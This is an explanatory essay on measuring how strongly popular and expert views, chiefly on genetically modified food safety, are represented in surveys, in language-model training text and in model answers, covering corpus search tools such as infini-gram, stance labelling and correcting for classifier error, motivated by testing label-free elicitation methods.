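# Measuring how strongly popular and expert views are represented in a language model's training text

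## Three different gaps between popular and expert views

On some questions of fact, most of the public disagrees with most specialists. In 2014, for example, a majority of American adults said genetically modified food was unsafe to eat, while nearly nine in ten scientists said it was safe. Researchers can use questions with a popular wrong answer to test whether a method of getting answers from a language model produces true answers or only popular ones.

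A weakness of the check is that opinion polls sample people, while a language model learns from text. The share of people who hold a view, the share of documents that assert it and the share of a model's answers that repeat it can differ widely on a single question.

### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It is first trained on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, news reports, forum posts and scientific papers. At each position in this text, the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable next time. This procedure, called next-token prediction, does not label sentences as true or false. If some documents continue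 "genetically modified food is" with "safe" and others with "dangerous", the model predicts best by giving both words some probability and using the surrounding text, such as the style of a medical journal or a campaign leaflet, to decide how much each should get.

The first stage produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may supply an answer or five more questions, because web pages often list questions one after another. Developers therefore usually train it further, on sample conversations and on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. The result is an instruction-trained model, often called a chat model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of the Llama 2 chat models used nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million items of preference feedback. This second stage can change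 which view a model states even though the corpus stays the same, so anyone who wants to infer something about the corpus from a chat model's answers first has to account for the effect of this training.

### Why anyone tests on questions that divide people

The second stage needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Wen and colleagues address tasks that are too hard for people to do this reliably. Their method is a form of label-free elicitation (they call it "unsupervised"), which means getting a model to say what is true by using its own consistency or internal representations instead of human labels. Their algorithm marks each claim in a batch true or false and searches for the set of marks that scores best on two criteria. The model should be able to predict each mark from all the others, and the marks should not contradict one another, as they would if two different answers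 to the same question were both marked true. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the method matched the accuracy of training on the correct labels.

Marks can be consistent and predictable from one another even when they follow something other than truth. A labeller might, for example, mark as true whatever most people believe. A model that has read enough to know what most people believe could predict each of these marks from the rest. The marks would also pass the contradiction check, provided the labeller picks one favourite answer per question. The scoring rule has no term that favours the true set over the popular one, so the result depends on which set the model predicts more easily. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs among the features that may be more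 salient to a model than truth, meaning that a method picks them up more readily.

Nobody would notice this failure on a task beyond human ability, because nobody would have the right answers to compare. So researchers need a testbed of questions with known answers to try a method on before they rely on it elsewhere. Questions that divide the public from specialists look well suited to this. The lay view is the answer most of the public gives, and the expert view is the answer most specialists in the field give. The expert view serves as the answer key, and the lay view stands in for the mistake a method might produce. It is a better stand-in than random errors, because a method that looks for coherence would be unlikely to select errors that don't fit together.

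The stand-in is imperfect because experts publish, so the right answer to a testbed question is already somewhere in the corpus. That may not be true of the questions the method is ultimately meant for. The first thing to know about such a test is therefore how much of the corpus gives the right answer, and a survey of the public does not measure that.

### Survey share, text share, answer share

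Three fractions keep the matter straight.

- The survey share, s, is the number of people who give the lay view divided by the number of people polled.
- The text share, t, is the amount of training text that asserts the lay view divided by the amount that takes a side on the question at all.
- The answer share, m, is the number of a model's answers or completions that give the lay view divided by the number it produces.

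The denominator of s includes people who say "don't know", and the denominator of m includes evasive replies, but the denominator of t excludes text that takes no side. Comparing t with s or m without accounting for this can create a false difference or hide a real one.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 people polled call some food unsafe, so s is 0.60. The corpus contains 1,000 equally long documents about the food. Of these, 700 describe it without taking a side, 90 state that it is unsafe and 210 state that it is safe, so t is 90/300, or 0.30. If a model trained on this corpus gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" a probability of 0.70, a researcher who draws answers at random according to those probabilities will get an m of about 0.30. A researcher who always takes the most likely answer will get an m of zero. The method of selecting answers therefore changes m by about 30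 percentage points, even though the public, the corpus and the model are the same.

### The case of genetically modified food

The standard figures come from two surveys that the Pew Research Center ran with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and reported in *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015). Pew interviewed 2,002 US adults by telephone in August 2014, and 3,748 US-based AAAS members completed an online survey that September and October. Pew found that 37% of the adults and 88% of the scientists thought genetically modified (GM) food safe to eat. This 51-point gap was the widest on any of the 13 issues Pew compared. Since 57% of the adults called GM food unsafe, s is 0.57 on this wording.

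AAAS members work in every discipline, and those in fields such as astronomy have little more expertise on GM maize than anyone else. However, there is better evidence for the expert view than the 88%. Pew Research Center (2016) gives a figure of 92% for working biomedical scientists with doctorates. It also cites a report from that year by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which found no persuasive evidence of harm to health from genetically engineered crops. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, a more recent review, describes the consensus as being that the GM food now on sale poses no greater risk than conventional food, but that each new product needs its own tests.

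The lay view is harder to establish. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey that offered three positions, 39% of US adults said GM foods were worse for health, 10% said better and 48% said no different. With that wording, the public's most common answer is close to the expert one, so the question would not belong in this kind of testbed. Many of the answers were also tentative. Pew first let people say they were not sure, and 26% did. When asked which way they leaned, 58% of the unsure chose "neither better nor worse". In a later survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans are narrowly divided over health effects of genetically modified foods*, about half of adults said "worse" and 44% said "neither". So s for American adults has been 0.57, 0.39 and about 0.5 within a few years, and much of the change probably comes from how the question was asked rather than from people changing their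 minds.

The gap also depends on who counts as the public. Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) reports that across 20 publics polled in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% called these foods unsafe, 13% called them safe, and 37% did not know enough to say. In Russia 70% said unsafe, while in Australia 31% said unsafe and 31% said safe. Excluding the undecided from the median figures, as the definition of t excludes neutral text, raises the lay view from 48% to roughly 79% (48 out of 61). It is not obvious which of these publics corresponds to a corpus gathered from across the web.

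The newest published figures do not settle s either, because they do not separate people who disagreed from people who had no opinion. Balagtas, Hubbell and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Food Insights*, report a February 2026 survey of more than 1,200 US adults from an opt-in online panel, in which 33% of retirees and 39% of everyone else agreed that GM food is safe to eat. Weighted by group size, that is about 37%, the same as in 2014. In the same survey, 24% of retirees and 31% of non-retirees agreed that food with deoxyribonucleic acid in it is unsafe. Deoxyribonucleic acid is DNA, which is in nearly everything people eat. Some survey answers may therefore be reactions to a technical word, not views that people would write about.

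### What the surveys leave out

The 57% and the 88% are shares of people, not of documents. A poll counts each adult once, whereas a corpus represents people according to how much they write and how often others copy it. A seed company, a campaign group and a textbook publisher can all have a large presence in a corpus, while most of the 2,002 adults polled by phone in August 2014 have probably never published anything on the subject. Similarly, the 88% is the proportion of scientists who think GM food is safe. It doesn't measure how many pages they have written saying so, or how that compares with the number written by everyone else.

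Some counts exist, at least for news reports. In *Misinformation in the media*, Lynas, Adams and Conrow (2022) read 535 articles on GM crops and food, published in English-language outlets between January 2019 and January 2021. They judged that 47 (9%) contradicted the scientific consensus, including 28 (11%) of the 247 that touched on human health. Comparing this 11% with the 57% doesn't by itself show that the press is far closer to the experts than the public is.

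That conclusion would be premature, because 11% is not t. The other 219 health articles were coded as "factual", but that doesn't mean they asserted that GM food is safe, and the great majority of factual articles in the whole collection were neutral in tone. Suppose that all 28 articles at odds with the consensus asserted that the food is unsafe. If all 219 of the others asserted that it is safe, t would be 28/247, or 0.11. If only 21 of them did, t would be 28/49, or 0.57, the same as the survey share. The published count is compatible with either. The figure also depends on which outlets were included. Lynas and colleagues deliberately added African newspapers, where they found a rate of about 20%, compared with 5% in North America. They are also open advocates of the technology, so it would be good to have someone else's coding alongside theirs, though their advocacy is no reason to dismiss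 their work.

Larger counts exist, but they measure something further from t. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* (Evanega, Conrow and colleagues, 2022), which shares authors with the count of 535 articles, analysed 103,084 articles and about 1.7 million social media posts from 2018 to 2020, most of them by computer. It rated 75% of the traditional coverage and 67% of the social media coverage favourable, and concluded that the news is substantially more neutral or positive about GM crops than the polls are. But "favourable" includes neutral items as well as positive ones, and it describes tone, so a story about higher yields can count as positive without mentioning whether the food is safe. *Chinese newspaper coverage of genetically modified organisms* (Du and Rachul, 2012) found that 48.1% of 77 articles in two Chinese newspapers were largely supportive of GM research, which is also different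 from claiming that the food is safe to eat. All these counts leave out textbooks, encyclopaedias, recipe blogs and most of the rest of a pretraining corpus. It seems likely that s and t differ for GM food, but these counts cannot establish by how much, or even in which direction.

### What each instrument observes

There are two places to look for something better, and the first is the text itself. A researcher with access to a corpus can search it for strings that express a claim, or have people or a program classify whole documents by stance (whether they assert, reject or merely mention the claim). Both techniques are meant to estimate t.

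m can also be measured in a model trained on the text. A researcher can give a base model the opening of a document and record how often it continues with the lay view, or can ask the question directly with no examples (a zero-shot question). Canavan and colleagues get a zero-shot score without collecting answers one by one, by comparing the probability the model gives to "Yes" as the next token with the probability it gives to "No".

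A researcher can reuse a pollster's wording. *Anamnesis (2026)*, which describes a platform for simulating surveys with language models, includes a prompt that reproduces a Pew question on how likely GM foods are to lead to health problems for the population as a whole. The four options range from "not at all likely" to "very likely". When Pew Research Center asked US adults this question in 2016, 16% chose "very likely" and 33% "fairly likely". Adding a model's probabilities for those two options would give an m that one can fairly compare with an s of 0.49. But the platform conditions the model on the backstory of an invented respondent, so its answers estimate what such a person would say. A researcher who wanted the model's own leaning would have to leave out the backstory.

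Free-form answers are harder to classify. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture (2025)* includes two model responses on whether organic food is healthier than GM food. One describes the debate as "ongoing and complex" and offers a balanced look at the facts. The other is written from what it labels a scientific perspective and criticizes misinformation and emotional appeals. The first response gives neither view but still counts in the denominator of m, so a model that hedges often enough will have a low answer share whatever its corpus contained.

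The lay view can prevail over the expert view among people, in the training text or in a model's answers. Published surveys document the first gap, and a lay–expert testbed starts from it. Suppose, though, that the lay view's share is 0.57 among people (s) but 0.10 in the text that takes a side (t). A label-free method that answers "safe" then agrees with both the experts and nine-tenths of that text, so its success cannot show whether it tracks the truth or what the text repeats most. If t is instead 0.90 but the model, asked directly, nearly always gives the expert answer, it is unclear whether the method had to overcome any lean towards the lay view. It remains to be settled whether public disagreement with the experts is enough for the testbed to test anything, or whether the corpus or the model must also lean towards the lay view.

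## Searching the corpus for a claim

A researcher can check whether a corpus leans towards the lay view by searching it for each view and counting the matches. A search engine cannot read through trillions of tokens for every query, so older phrase indexes listed every short phrase in advance with its count. They usually stopped at five words, because the list grows so quickly with the length of the phrase. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the table of five-token phrases for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes. An index that stops at five words has no entry for a six-word claim such as "GM food is safe to eat".

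### How infini-gram counts a phrase

Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, indexes a corpus with a suffix array rather than a list of phrases. It first turns the corpus into a token array, a row of numbers that each stand for a token, with a marker between documents. A suffix is the text from a given token to the end of the row, so a corpus of N tokens has N suffixes. The suffix array lists the starting position of every suffix, with the suffixes in dictionary order.

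Suppose the whole corpus is "gm food is safe gm food is bad", with its tokens numbered from 1 to 8. In alphabetical order, the suffixes are:

| Place in the list | Starting position | Text from that position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | bad |
| 2 | 6 | food is bad |
| 3 | 2 | food is safe gm food is bad |
| 4 | 5 | gm food is bad |
| 5 | 1 | gm food is safe gm food is bad |
| 6 | 7 | is bad |
| 7 | 3 | is safe gm food is bad |
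| 8 | 4 | safe gm food is bad |

The middle column is the suffix array. (The real engine sorts by the numbers that stand for the tokens, but the principle is the same.) Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are always next to each other, like the two that begin with "food is" in places 2 and 3. The engine can therefore count a phrase by finding only the first and last suffixes that begin with it.

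The program finds each boundary by binary search. It looks at the middle entry of the list, checks whether the boundary lies before or after it, discards the other half and repeats. About 40 halvings are enough for a list of 1.4 trillion entries. On RedPajama, an open corpus of that size, Liu and colleagues report an average of less than 20 milliseconds per count, and the length of the phrase makes almost no difference. The index for RedPajama takes about 10 terabytes of disk space, because each token needs two bytes in the token array and five in the suffix array.

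Each entry in the block also points back into the text. The engine can follow this pointer, find where the enclosing document starts and ends, and return the document, along with its web address or other details if the corpus includes them. Someone studying a claim needs this at least as much as the count, because it lets them read the matching pages.

Queries can also join phrases with AND and OR. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the public search service, OR binds before AND, which is the reverse of the usual convention. The query "GM food OR GMO AND unsafe OR dangerous" therefore matches either name within 100 tokens of either adjective, unless the user sets a different limit. If one side of an AND has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines a random subset of documents and estimates the count. According to the documentation, this can produce a zero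 even for simple pairs such as "birds AND oil". For common words, it is better to raise the 50,000-match threshold, or at least not to rely on a count of zero.

### Other search tools

The index in infini-gram is several times larger than the text, which makes it hard to search a large part of the web. *Infini-gram Mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the index to 44% of the size of the corpus with an FM-index, a compressed structure common in bioinformatics. The FM-index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and replaces the text with a rearranged copy, which compresses well because identical characters tend to cluster. When a query needs a missing entry or a piece of the original text, the engine reconstructs it from the rearranged copy. Because of this extra work, counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting one of a thousand characters takes up to 25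 seconds. But the smaller index allowed Xu and colleagues to cover 46 terabytes of text, including three 2025 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Infini-gram mini searches raw bytes, whereas the original engine matches only whole tokens. A byte search for "GM food is safe" therefore also counts "GM food is safer than its critics claim". Adding a full stop to the query would exclude that sentence, along with every sentence that continues after "safe".

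Xu and colleagues used the engine to search web text for benchmark questions and found that up to 40% of the entries in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, were contaminated. A lay–expert testbed needs the same check. If a question and its answer key are both online, a model may give the expert answer because it saw them in training.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes an earlier platform that also offers counts and document search. The platform runs its searches on Elasticsearch, a general-purpose search engine.

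OLMoTrace works in the opposite direction, starting from something a model has written. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in that data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the response, favouring long ones with uncommon words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole exchange.

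OLMoTrace's limit of ten documents makes it unsuitable for estimating t, but the tool could help a researcher find wordings they would not have thought of. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as support for it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly at finding the source of code snippets longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed, because each new name breaks the match. Paraphrasing a sentence would presumably have the same effect.

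### Turning a view into a query

All of these tools search for strings, but people can word the same view in many ways. So the researcher needs an answer family for each side, which is a list of wordings that give the same answer. It is best to write both lists before looking at any counts, because otherwise it is easy to keep adding wordings until the result looks right.

After counting each wording, the researcher has to remove overlaps. Every copy of "GM food is safe to eat" also contains "GM food is safe", so the researcher should drop the longer phrase from the list. A single page may also use several wordings, or repeat one 20 times. To count documents, the researcher can retrieve the matching pages and count each once.

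The totals then go into a log ratio:

L = log₂(lay total ÷ expert total)

L is zero when the totals are equal, and each change of one in L doubles or halves their ratio. If the matches were representative of all the text that takes a side, t would be 2^L ÷ (1 + 2^L). Errors that shrink both totals in the same proportion cancel in the ratio. Other errors may not, so the researcher should also recalculate L with each wording left out in turn and report how much it changes.

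In the following example all the counts are invented, and overlaps are already gone.

| Wording | Side | Count | L without this wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMOs are bad for you | lay | 2,800 | −2.74 |
| GM foods are dangerous | lay | 700 | −1.28 |
| GM food is unsafe | lay | 500 | −1.19 |
| GM foods are safe | expert | 6,000 | +1.00 |
| GM food is safe | expert | 1,000 | −0.81 |
| GMOs are safe to eat | expert | 1,000 | −0.81 |

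The lay total is 4,000 and the expert total is 8,000, so L is −1 and t would be about 0.33. Removing "GMOs are bad for you" would lower t to 0.13, while removing "GM foods are safe" would raise it to 0.67 and put the lay view ahead. A researcher who reported only the −1 would hide that the result depends on a single phrase.

Reading some of the matches might show what is wrong. The string "GM foods are safe" also occurs inside "whether GM foods are safe", which takes no side. If 2,500 of the 6,000 matches were like this, subtracting them would move L to −0.46. The lay phrase "GMOs are bad for you" probably appears less often in neutral questions, so this error doesn't cancel out. Pages that mention a claim to reject it are much harder to subtract, because they word the rejection in many different ways.

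Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used infini-gram to count sentences from well-known books and ran into several problems that would also affect searches for claims. An exact count is a lower bound on how often a sentence appears, since a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to hide a copy. It is not a lower bound on the number of people asserting the claim, which could be smaller than the count for the reasons above. Queries as long as a 140-word paragraph typically returned zero even though the book was certainly in the corpus. A zero can also mean that the service was down, so Nik Khah began each batch with a phrase known to be in the corpus and discarded the batch if that phrase returned nothing.

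The same work shows that people can guess wrong about which wordings exist. Nik Khah altered 12 famous lines, hoping to produce sentences that nobody had written, but two of them were already in the corpus.

An alternative is to search for keywords and let the wording vary. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, did this for 12 disputed medical claims, using the *What's In My Big Data?* platform to find documents containing a pair of terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism". Many of these documents had nothing to do with the claim, so they kept only those in which the two terms occurred within 200 characters of each other. They took at most 100 documents for each pair and had a language model sort them into supporting, opposing and unclear. Scaling the results up to the whole of Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute, they estimated that 46,000 documents support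 a link between vaccines and autism, or 31% of those that take a side. This approach catches wordings that nobody listed, but its accuracy depends on how well the model judges what each document asserts.

### Counts of names and judgements of popularity

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) made the most thorough comparison of corpus counts with a model's answers. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, they tested whether a model's judgments of popularity come from how often names occur in its training text. They used infini-gram to index 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo training data, then randomly sampled 5,000 each of people, places, organisations, artworks and products from Wikidata, a public database. They measured each entity's exposure by counting occurrences of its name and aliases, after GPT-4.1 had removed ambiguous aliases such as "us" for the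 United States. From each type they kept the 200 entities with the lowest exposure ("sparse") and the 200 with the highest ("popular"), 2,000 in all.

They compared exposure with three other measures. The first was the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to December 2024. For the second, they asked two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to rate each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and averaged three ratings. For the third, they asked the models which of two entities was more popular. They repeated the question three times for each pair, took the majority answer, and combined the results into one ranking with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model.

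The table gives the average Spearman correlation with exposure across the five types. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure compared with exposure | All entities | Sparse | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Ratings, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Ratings, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
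| Pairwise choices, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Pairwise choices, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations for all entities are high partly because of how Mozafari and colleagues chose the sample. They pooled the rarest 4% of each type with the most common 4% and left out everything between. With two groups of 200, a measure that always ranked the popular entities above the sparse ones, but ordered each group at random, would have an expected correlation with exposure of 0.75, which is about what page views score. So a model could do nearly as well as these models did just by telling well-known entities from obscure ones. The separate columns for sparse and popular entities show how well the measures capture finer differences, and the correlations there are modest. But correlations tend to shrink when a sample covers only a narrow range, so a random sample of entities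 would probably give correlations between those within each group and those for the pooled sample.

Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. The published correlations don't test this directly, because all of them are with exposure. The 32B model's pairwise choices correlate slightly better with exposure than page views do (0.795 against 0.755), but a direct test would also need the correlation between the models' judgements and page views. The word "explains" in the title is also a little strong, because text about a famous city both mentions it often and describes it as famous, and a model could have learned the city's popularity from either.

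Even so, the study shows that counting at this scale is feasible and that the counts have some relation to a model's answers. Claims are much harder to count than names. A name has a handful of aliases, but no list can cover every wording of a claim, and a text that contains a claim may be denying it or attributing it to someone else. Asking which of two cities is more popular is also close to asking which one people write about more, but whether GM food is safe is not a question about how much people write. Mozafari and colleagues leave claims, events and topics to future work.

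No later study seems to have taken this up. The closest is earlier work by Jia and colleagues, who also compared their document estimates with models' replies. The replies correlated more closely with the share of documents supporting a claim than with the raw number. That is a reason to report a ratio, though it rests on only 12 claims.

### Which text to search

A phrase's count can differ greatly between stages of building a corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for the Allen Institute's models of the same name. The process started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and non-English text left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last step cut long passages that recurred across the remaining text, such as page headers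 and footers.

None of these steps depends on which side a page takes, but deduplication can greatly change the balance between sides. Suppose 500 websites copy a campaign leaflet against GM food, and 20 copy a summary of the scientific evidence. The leaflet outnumbers the summary by 25 to 1 in the raw crawl, but deduplication leaves one copy of each.

Ettinger and colleagues then put some of the repetition back. They use a classifier to score each web page for quality, then repeat the best pages and leave out the worst. In their example, the bottom 40% of the text is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. If the summary of the evidence were in the top group and the leaflet in the bottom one, the model would train on the summary seven times and never on the leaflet. But a well-written leaflet might score higher than a dry summary, because the classifier was trained to recognise quality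 from chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. It gives higher scores to pages that resemble those, whether or not they are correct. Weighting pages by these scores probably helps the expert view on most questions, but Ettinger and colleagues did not measure this.

The choice of sources matters too. About 76% of the tokens in the final mix come from general web pages and 13.6% from academic PDFs. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%, about 1/320 of the PDFs' share, so an estimate of t from Wikipedia would cover only a tiny part of the training text. Within the web pages, the developers also raised the share of science, mathematics and technology because this improved the test scores of small trial models.

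For a lay–expert testbed, the text to search is the final mix, including its repetitions, because the model trained on it. Searching the deduplicated pool instead measures how many distinct pages support each side. The Olmo 3 release includes both, as well as a 157-billion-token sample of the mix. The sample is about 2.6% of the full mix, so a wording that occurs 400 times in the full mix would occur about 11 times in the sample. The sample is therefore large enough for searching common phrases but not rare ones.

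Searching the final mix still misses the later stages of training. After up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, the Olmo 3 base models were trained on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data, which includes instruction data and examples of written-out reasoning, and then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text they could handle. The index that Mozafari and colleagues built covers these stages but not the conversations and preference data that came afterwards, even though they tested the instruction-trained versions of the models. Nik Khah's counts for OLMo 2 leave out even the last stage of base-model training.

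Adding the later data to the total would hide its contribution. The OLMoTrace paper reports that post-training data makes up 1.6 billion of the largest OLMo 2 model's 4.6 trillion training tokens, or about 0.03%. Those tokens could all favour the expert view without visibly changing t, yet this is the stage that can change which view a chat model states. It makes more sense to search each stage separately and report a ratio for each.

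Computing power and storage may limit which corpora a researcher can search. The public service lists ready-made indexes for the OLMo 2 data, Dolma, RedPajama, C4 and the Pile, but none for Olmo 3. Mozafari and colleagues built their own, which took 16 large computers seven days and required about 100 terabytes of storage.

### Models whose training data are secret

Most developers do not publish their training data, so anyone testing their models has to search an open corpus and hope it is similar to the data the model was trained on. One result suggests it may not be. Nik Khah counted the same 747 sentences from six novels in the OLMo 2 pretraining mix and in the Pile, and the counts had a rank correlation of only 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in the OLMo 2 mix and about 10 times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in the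 OLMo 2 mix and 14 times in the Pile.

Counts of claims are probably more reliable than this suggests. Most of the variation was between books, so it largely reflects how many copies of each novel happened to get into each corpus. A popular belief appears on thousands of unrelated pages, and the ratio between two sides should be more stable than the count of one sentence.

The estimates by Jia and colleagues support this to some extent. For 10 of their 12 medical claims, the share of documents in support differed by less than 10 percentage points between Dolma and RedPajama. The same three claims had majority support in both: that fluoride causes cancer, that the Gerson diet treats cancer, and that magnets help with arthritis. Results from C4, a smaller and older corpus, matched less well. In C4, 58% of the documents that took a side supported treating autism with MMS, a bleach sold as a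 remedy, compared with 6% in Dolma. But the C4 figure is based on an estimated eight supporting documents. C4 also predates COVID-19, so it can't be used to measure support for claims that 5G masts cause the disease or that ivermectin cures it.

If several large web corpora lean the same way on a question, it is reasonable to guess that a secret corpus from the same period does too. The guess is weaker when the lean is slight, because the developer's filters, repetitions, licensed books and machine-written text could all shift the balance, and outsiders cannot check them. If the open corpora disagree, they are little help in guessing the balance of the secret one. Finding no copies of a claim in the open corpora does not prove that it was absent from the secret one. Researchers who need to measure t would do better to run the testbed on an open model such as Olmo 3, where they can search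 the text it was trained on.

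## Classifying what documents assert

A page that debunks a myth usually repeats it, so a search for the myth also finds its critics. In an invented example, a search for a myth returns 12,000 passages and a search for its correction returns 3,000. The myth seems to lead by 4 to 1, which would make t 0.80. But suppose 60% of the myth's hits are debunkings. Then 4,800 passages assert the myth and 10,200 reject it (7,200 debunkings plus the 3,000 corrections), so t is 4,800/15,000, or 0.32. (This assumes that every passage takes a side and that no passage turned up in both searches.)

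Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes "the vaccine alters your DNA" uses the words to make a claim, while someone who writes "the story that the vaccine alters your DNA is wrong" only mentions the claim. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, compared 1,826 harmful statements with replies that people wrote to counter them. The longest stretch of text shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words, so a short search phrase could easily match both. Rebuttals on social media also tend to lack quotation marks, which makes them hard to filter automatically.

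The share of matches that assert a claim can be low. For *COVID-19 and the 5G Conspiracy Theory*, researchers read 233 tweets about the supposed link between 5G masts and the disease. Of these, 81 (about a third) asserted the link, 75 denounced the theory and 77 did neither, so t for this sample is 81/(81 + 75), or 0.52. The sample left out tweets that replied to or mentioned another user. Many rebuttals are presumably replies, so the theory may have had less support in the full set of tweets.

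### Labelling documents by stance

A researcher can deal with this by labelling documents instead of counting strings. The researcher first retrieves documents about the claim or samples the corpus. A language model then labels each document as asserting the claim, rejecting it or staying neutral. People label a random subset without seeing the model's labels, and the researcher compares the two sets of labels to correct the estimate of how many documents take each position.

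*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* describes the hand-labelled collection closest to the lay–expert case, which comes from a contest between search systems. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker wrote 50 questions about medical treatments, such as whether to put ice on a burn, and chose the correct answer to each from a credible source. The search systems then retrieved pages from an unfiltered version of C4. Human assessors recorded whether each useful page supported the treatment, dissuaded readers from it or did neither.

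The assessors were told not to look at the answer key while judging pages. The organisers combined the judgments with the key afterwards, and a page recommending ice for a burn counted as incorrect because the key lists ice as unhelpful. It makes sense to label lay and expert views the same way, because a labeller who is thinking about the right answer may read an ambiguous page as agreeing with it. A language model used as the labeller has probably learned the expert view already, but the prompt can at least avoid stating it.

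These labels don't give a value for t, because the assessors read only pages that the systems ranked highly, and many of the systems were designed to put correct pages first. The assessors also ran out of time after 35 questions. But the collection would be a good test for a classifier that labels health claims.

Gligorić and colleagues tested how well language models separate use from mention. GPT-4 mistook 23.4% of misinformation rebuttals for uses of the claim, but mistook only 3.9% of the original posts for mentions. Counting rebuttals as uses would inflate t for a myth. When asked instead whether each text was misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.2% of rebuttals and missed 8.0% of the posts. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the two prompts gave different enough results to justify trying several wordings on the hand-labelled documents before choosing one.

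### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier that makes many mistakes can still produce a good estimate of t if the researcher knows how often it makes each kind. Consider only the documents that take a side. The classifier's sensitivity is the fraction of documents asserting the myth that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the fraction of documents rejecting the myth that it labels correctly. The share of documents it labels as asserting the myth, p, includes both real assertions and mislabelled rejections:

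p = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels from language models.

GPT-4's results on use and mention correspond to a sensitivity of 0.961 and a specificity of 0.766. With these error rates, it would label about 7,000 of the 15,000 passages in the invented example as assertions. This makes p 0.467, which puts the myth almost level with its correction. The formula recovers the true value:

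t = (0.467 + 0.766 − 1) ÷ (0.961 + 0.766 − 1) = 0.233 ÷ 0.727 = 0.32

Corrections in real studies can be just as large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model flagged 9.7% of 2,977 UK police incident logs as showing signs of homelessness, and correcting for its errors reduced the share to 2.9%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. For GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older model that Gligorić and colleagues tested, the denominator was only 0.255, so an error of 2 percentage points in p would become an error of about 8 points in t. The formula also returns a negative share when the observed share is lower than the false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. For GPT-4 on rebuttals, this would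 happen at any p below 0.234. A negative result could be due to chance or to error rates that came from the wrong kind of document.

The correction assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate throughout the collection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific reviews and calls this assumption "plausible but untested" for one type of pair that was missing from the hand-labelled set. A classifier would probably label a fact-checking page with "FALSE" at the top more accurately than a sarcastic forum thread. The hand-labelled documents should therefore be a random sample of the documents the estimate covers. To show the remaining uncertainty, the researcher can repeatedly resample both the classified and the hand-labelled documents and recalculate t, much as *AuAu* (2026) does when estimating how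 often language models give authoritarian answers.

Annotators may also disagree about the reference labels. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, a model labelled 23.3% of posts as educational. The corrected share was 19.5% with the final reference labels, but 12.7% with the first annotator's labels and 24.0% with the second's. It is worth calculating t separately for each annotator before trusting any one value.

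### Finding documents about a narrow claim

A uniform sample of a corpus contains very few documents about any narrow claim. If one document in 100,000 discusses the claim, a sample of 500,000 will contain about five. If three of those five assert the lay view, the estimate of t is 0.60, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

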